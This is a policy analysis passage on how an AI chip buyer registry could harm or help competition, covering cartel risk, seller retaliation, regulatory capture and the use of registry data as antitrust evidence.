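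A chip buyer registry would favor established buyers if companies had to open an account before they could take delivery. They would get accounts quickly, while a new cloud company might lose a customer during the months it waited for an official to study its ownership. One solution is to give the buyer a provisional account if the registry's operator has not decided within, say, ten working days. The operator would have to give reasons for any refusal, and the buyer could appeal. A smuggler's shell company could also get a provisional account, so these accounts should be limited to perhaps 100 chips. The operator should also ignore how many chips an applicant has bought before.

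### What sellers could learn from the data

If a registry gave sellers information about one another, it could help them keep prices high. Cartels are hard to sustain because each member can make more money by secretly selling more than its agreed share. Suppose three makers of high-bandwidth memory agreed to ship only a million stacks each per quarter, and one of them shipped 1.2 million. The other two would see prices fall but couldn't be sure why, because demand might have weakened. If the registry published a total of 3.2 million a few weeks later, they would know that someone had cheated.

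In 2005 the memory makers Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to taking part in a cartel that fixed the prices of ordinary computer memory. OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) includes the case in its discussion of AI hardware. A registry would need delivery figures from both companies and from Micron to check for secret chip production, but the three companies should not see one another's figures.

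US antitrust agencies used to offer a rule of thumb for sharing industry data safely, which they wrote for health care but other industries also relied on. An independent party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because they thought it too lenient. Chip data would have failed it anyway, since there are only three big memory makers and Nvidia alone supplies about two-thirds of new compute. Combining companies into one total therefore doesn't protect competition very well in this market. A long delay matters more, because a cartel could do little with the news that a member had cheated a year ago.

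A dominant seller could also use the data against its customers. Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 chips from Nvidia and tries out 2,000 from AMD. If Nvidia learned of the AMD order, it could move the company to the back of the queue for its next chip, which in a shortage might hurt more than a higher price. A seller also has to know what its customers buy elsewhere if it wants to reward loyalty. In a partial precedent, the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of their processors from it, although EU courts later annulled the fine.

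This is a problem for a lookup tool like the one drug distributors use. An exact copy would show Nvidia that one other designer had sold chips to the cloud company, and with so few designers, Nvidia could probably guess which. The chip version should instead send the warning to the registry's operator, who could then tell the seller to wait without saying how many other suppliers there were.

In Belfield's account of the Arm case, the European Commission feared that companies using Arm's designs would stop sharing sensitive plans with Arm if Nvidia, their competitor, owned it. Buyers might similarly give a registry as little information as possible if they thought a seller would see it.

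If the American designers agreed among themselves to stop supplying a buyer that had broken the registry's rules, the buyer could sue them for an illegal boycott. A government order to stop supply would largely avoid this risk and prevent the designers from using the registry as an excuse to punish a company they disliked.

### Depending on one company's records

A regulator that gets most of its information from Nvidia may become reluctant to do anything that weakens Nvidia. The company would help write the reporting format, lend engineers to explain it and answer the regulator's questions. If the Justice Department later proposed breaking up Nvidia, the registry's staff might well object that this would disrupt their records.

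There is little direct evidence so far that large chip suppliers influence enforcement. Nvidia's general counsel contacted Commerce Department investigators in August 2025 to ask about their inquiry into Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting chips, according to a New York Times report cited by NDTV Profit. The newspaper found no evidence that the contact influenced the outcome, but it does show how easily a large supplier can reach the officials who depend on it for information.

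The registry's staff would also have less reason to protect Nvidia from a breakup than they might think. If a court split the company in two, the staff would have only one more designer to audit, and they could compare records from two firms instead of relying on one.

Governments already have stronger reasons to go easy on Nvidia than a registry would give them. A Justice Department spokesperson declined to discuss the antitrust investigation with Reuters but said the department would keep prioritising the advancement of AI. China also appears willing to trade away its own investigations, which suggests that officials treat chip companies as part of foreign policy. It would still be sensible to keep the registry separate from the antitrust agency and to bar its staff from working for a chip seller for a few years after they leave.

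### Evidence for competition authorities

A registry could also make it easier to detect unfair treatment of customers. Suppose 40 cloud companies order similar numbers of the same Nvidia chip in the same month. Those that buy only from Nvidia wait 14 weeks on average, and those that have also bought from AMD wait 26. The pattern might have an innocent explanation, such as late payments or unfinished buildings, but it would give an antitrust official a good reason to ask Nvidia for its internal emails.

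The official would need the date of each order as well as the date of delivery to find the pattern. Proposed registries record only the sale, so they would have to add the order date, which is already on the paperwork. The official would also need permission to use the data, because US confidentiality rules let agencies share export information for export enforcement, which is not the purpose of an antitrust inquiry. The Justice Department can already demand sales records from Nvidia during an investigation, so a registry would mainly help officials notice a problem before a customer dared to complain.

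Registry data could also help define the market. The Verfassungsblog article gave Intel 62 per cent of the GPU market and Nvidia 20 per cent, evidently because its source counted the graphics processors inside ordinary computers. Nvidia's share of new AI compute is more than three times as large. Courts often decide antitrust cases largely on which market definition they accept, and reliable totals would make the narrower definition easier to defend.

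Some of what worries competition authorities would not appear in a registry. It would not show that Nvidia had refused to supply a start-up, or record the Groq deal, which moved technology and people instead of chips. The OECD also lists investment partnerships and companies' stakes in one another among the features of this industry that matter for competition. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) profiled 25 leading AI companies and examined the relationships between all 300 possible pairs. A record of chip sales would cover only a small part of those relationships.

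Some researchers would prefer to regulate the industry before harm occurs. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that this would probably work better than antitrust cases, which come afterwards. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* suggests rules that guarantee equal terms for access to AI models and hardware. A registry could help enforce equal delivery times, but equal prices would be harder to enforce. Officials would have to record what each buyer paid, which is the information most useful to a cartel.

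### Where the remedies conflict

A high reporting threshold is the simplest way to protect small companies, but it would also hide the smugglers who buy through them. It would be better to vary the threshold by duty. Sellers could report every order above 100 chips, while buyers below 12 million TPP would only have to open an account and confirm what they received. Larger owners would also file a yearly statement of their holdings and pay for an audit.

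A ban on commercial use of the data is hard to enforce. If Nvidia's compliance staff learned that a customer had bought AMD chips, nobody could verify that they had kept it from the sales team. A ban with large fines is still worth having because it would deter a company from building a system to exploit the data. But the registry's operator should rely mainly on withholding the information from sellers.

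No government has run a chip buyer registry long enough to show how it affects competition, so most of these harms are predictions. The US rule of November 2026 could provide some evidence fairly soon. In Malaysia and the other four countries, a seller needs a licence to supply a small local company but only has to file a monthly report when it supplies a small American-owned one. Nvidia and its server makers have records of their sales to both groups from before the rule. If sales to both groups fell relative to sales to large buyers, the cost of reporting and checking customers would be a likely cause. If only sales to the local companies fell, the licences would probably be the cause, and a registry without them might do much less harm.
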